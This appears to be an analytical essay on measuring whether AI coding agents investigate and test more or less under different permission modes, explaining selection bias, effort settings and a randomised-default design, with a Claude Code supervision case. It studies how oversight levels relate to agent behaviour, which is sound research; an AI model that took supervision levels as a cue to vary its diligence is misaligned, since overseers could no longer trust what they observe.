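If a company published the average number of tests its coding system ran in each permission mode, the difference could not be attributed to discretion alone, because users don't grant permissions at random.

Suppose the system runs two tests on a routine task and six on a risky one, regardless of mode. The two kinds of task are equally common, and users choose Full Access for 80% of the routine tasks and 20% of the risky ones, and Ask for the rest. The system will then average 2.8 tests per task in Full Access and 5.2 in Ask. Discretion would appear to reduce testing, even though it has no effect.

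Better models can create the opposite illusion, that discretion makes the system diligent. If an older model always runs two tests and a newer one always runs six, and users trust the newer one with Full Access four times as often, the same arithmetic gives an average of 5.2 tests in Full Access and 2.8 in Ask.

Following one user over time doesn't solve the problem, because users can change permissions in response to the quality of the work. After good results in February, the user in the Claude Code case scaled up to many sessions that each ran unattended for half an hour or more. When the work got worse, the user went back to supervising a single session. Interruptions rose from 0.9 to 11.4 per 1,000 tool calls between the first period and late March. In the logs, close supervision would correlate with little reading, but here the poor work seems to have come before the supervision.

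Effort settings complicate this further because, at a higher level, Claude both reads more files and goes longer without checking in. Sessions with fewer questions to the user would therefore tend to show more investigation even if every user had granted the same permissions. One of OpenAI's suggested prompts for Astra includes both an instruction to treat a request as permission to act and an instruction not to settle for a partial solution to save effort or tokens. If a customer adds that prompt and the system then works harder, the instruction about effort is enough to explain the change.

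Wider permissions can also let an agent investigate in ways it couldn't before. Codex needs approval to go online in Ask mode, so it may search the web more in Full Access simply because it doesn't need approval there.

A developer could avoid most of these problems by randomising the default permission mode for new users who agree to take part, while keeping the model, effort level and prompt fixed. Defaults have a strong influence. When Anthropic lowered the default effort in March, most users kept the new level even though it added notices and made the setting easier to change. The developer would then compare users by the default they were assigned, including those who switched, because dropping them would bring back the bias that arises when users choose their own mode. To separate motivation from access, it would count only investigation that both modes allow without approval, such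 as reading workspace files before the first edit.
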